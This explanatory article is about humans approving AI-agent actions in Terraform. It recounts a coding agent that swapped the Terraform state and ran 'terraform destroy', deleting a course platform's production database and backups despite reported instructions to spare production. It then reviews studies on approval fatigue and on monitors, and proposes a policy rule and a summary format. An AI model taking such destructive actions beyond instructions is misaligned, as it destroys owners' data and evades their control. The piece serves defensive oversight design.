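On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to give the new site its own Terraform setup. He chose instead to add the site to the setup that ran the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

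He had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch, listing about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was already applying the plan by the time he noticed this. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

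He then told the agent to delete only the duplicate resources, and according to the interview he also told it to leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource in the state, because this would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found that logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers, along with two and a half years of students' coursework. The automated backups disappeared too. He upgraded his AWS support plan, and AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account and restored it 24 hours after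 the deletion.

He had several chances to prevent the loss.

| Moment | What he could see | What could have stopped the loss |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | About a hundred new resources | Finding the missing state before anything ran |
| Cleanup | The agent's account of which resources were duplicates | Checking the full list, and that the cleanup had finished, before bringing over the archive |
| Archive unpacked | No warning, because no check covered the state file | Looking at which resources the state now contained |
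| Destroy | A command and a plausible reason for it | Reading the list of resources it would delete |

Schema validation couldn't have helped, because it doesn't check the state. The first plan did show a warning, but he recognised it only after the apply had started.

At the last step, he judged the command by what he thought the Terraform state contained. By default, `terraform destroy` lists everything it will delete and waits for approval, but his timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that wait. He teaches Terraform, so lack of expertise wasn't the problem.

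*Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) lists practices that would have made the loss less likely, including remote state, plans attached to pull requests, applies that run only in a pipeline, and deletion protection. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork, which sells such a pipeline, but the advice is standard. Remote state would have prevented the misleading first plan. Deletion protection would have been the most useful safeguard at the end, because it works even when the owner has let the command run.

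Grigorev has since adopted remote state and deletion protection. He also keeps backups outside Terraform and tests every night that one of them can be restored. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

### How carefully people approve

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people read Terraform plans. The closest evidence concerns other agent actions.

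Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by an office agent. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The file name and recipient look fine, and the problem is visible only in how the agent made the file. Someone approving `terraform destroy` faces the same difficulty when the agent has swapped the state a few steps earlier.

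Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

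Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising the facts could be due to chance, since the plausible effect ranges from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful actions. Real approvers may do worse, because harmful requests are rare at work and people come to expect harmless ones.

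People who keep clicking "approve" also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Like a merge rate, that figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

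A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's results, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default in its product, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the human block rate is low enough to be worrying even if the estimate has a large error.

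Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which are outlines of proposed work rather than Terraform plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. That may be right, but an outline also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't seem to take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who read diffs checked some actions more closely, including changes to infrastructure and databases. Wu and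 colleagues suggest that a diff gives them something concrete to examine.

Approval requests often don't show the concrete effects of a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. The command `terraform destroy` is just as uninformative, because what it destroys depends entirely on the Terraform state.

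### Sending only the risky plans to a person

If approvers' attention is limited, a team has to decide where to direct it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. It argues that the second provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome.

Many teams may already be skipping review to save attention. In Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report*, a survey of more than 400 infrastructure decision makers, 76% were willing to apply AI-written Terraform to production with little or no scrutiny. According to DataCenterNews, a third would do so with no review and 43% with minimal review. Spacelift sells a platform for controlling such changes, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The survey question was also about willingness rather than past behavior, and minimal review is enough for some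 small changes.

The alternative to skipping review is to choose which plans get one. The shop could use a policy rule to make the choice:

```rego
package shop.review

needs_person contains msg if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s will be deleted", [rc.address])
}

needs_person contains msg if {
  created := [rc.address |
    some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
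    rc.change.actions == ["create"]
  ]
  count(created) > 20
  msg := sprintf("%d new resources", [count(created)])
}
```

If `needs_person` is empty, the pipeline applies the plan. Otherwise, it shows the messages to an approver and waits for her decision. The first part would catch the replacement of the orders database. The second would have caught the first plan at DataTalks.Club, which would have passed a rule that checked only for deletions. The limit of 20 is arbitrary. A real version would also cover wider permissions, public network access and important values that are unknown until apply.

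Choosing which changes to review by the type of edit is less reliable. Barrak and colleagues tentatively sort agent changes into those that seem suitable for delegation and those that need a targeted review. They put modifications of existing resources in the first group, because maintainers accept agents' modifications about as often as people's and few carry obvious risks. But the shop's new line is also a modification, so it would fall into the group suitable for delegation. The researchers chose their thresholds after seeing the results and describe them as exploratory.

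Spacelift's *Guardrails for AI-Generated Infrastructure* recommends requiring approval from particular reviewers when a pull request touches access permissions, networking or state storage. That is useful, but the shop's edit touches none of these. Spacelift also suggests setting an agent's freedom by environment. The agent could apply changes by itself in a sandbox, open pull requests for staging, and only make suggestions for production. This is easy to enforce if the environments are separate, but DataTalks.Club kept development and production in one Terraform state.

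People already ration their attention in much the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 surveyed practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. However, Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. This is a good reason for a team to agree on shared rules.

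One experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval requests doesn't by itself make approvers more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action separately let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting or spending. This group received about 11 requests instead of 18 but let through roughly 60% of the overreaching actions.

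They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved most of the excessive actions when asked. The result suggests that if a team already knows it never wants a certain change, the rule should forbid it instead of asking a person each time. It doesn't show that fewer requests cause worse decisions, because the groups differed in more than the number of requests.

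Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that an automatic monitor should decide the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The monitor they tested tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked both violations and uncertain cases. It cut the harmful actions carried out by one small model from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

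A team can also test its approvers directly. It could occasionally submit a plan with a known fault, block the pipeline from applying it, and count how often someone objects. This would measure review quality in a way that merge rates can't.

### Summaries written by a model

A model can summarize a plan of several hundred lines in a paragraph, but this risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. They warn that people have to trust the summary of consequences too, and propose testing whether approvers notice a deliberately false one. No published study appears to have done this for Terraform plans.

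The DataTalks.Club incident shows how hard such explanations can be to judge. The agent correctly explained why the first plan was so long. Its reason for using `terraform destroy` was just as plausible, but running the command deleted the platform.

A summary written by the agent that made the change tends to share that agent's blind spots, as does a rule the agent writes. In the shop example, the agent could truthfully report that every scanner passes, and an approver who read only that summary would approve the deletion of the orders. A second model that reads the plan might write a better summary, but it could still mention the deletion so far down that the approver misses it.

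It's safer to have an ordinary program extract the most serious facts from the JSON plan and print them first. Below them, a model can explain the rest, with links to the relevant lines. Following the design of Hossain and colleagues, the request for approval should also quote the original instruction, so that the approver compares the plan with what somebody asked for. For the shop, it might begin like this:

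```
Requested:    "Encrypt the orders database."
Plan:         DELETES aws_db_instance.orders, then creates an empty one
Cause:        storage_encrypted changes from false to true
Not in plan:  what the old database contains
              whether a usable backup exists
```

A program can fill in the plan and its cause without a language model. The approver has to fill in the last two points herself by looking at the database and asking whoever runs the backups. She finds two years of orders, rejects the plan, and asks for an encrypted copy instead.
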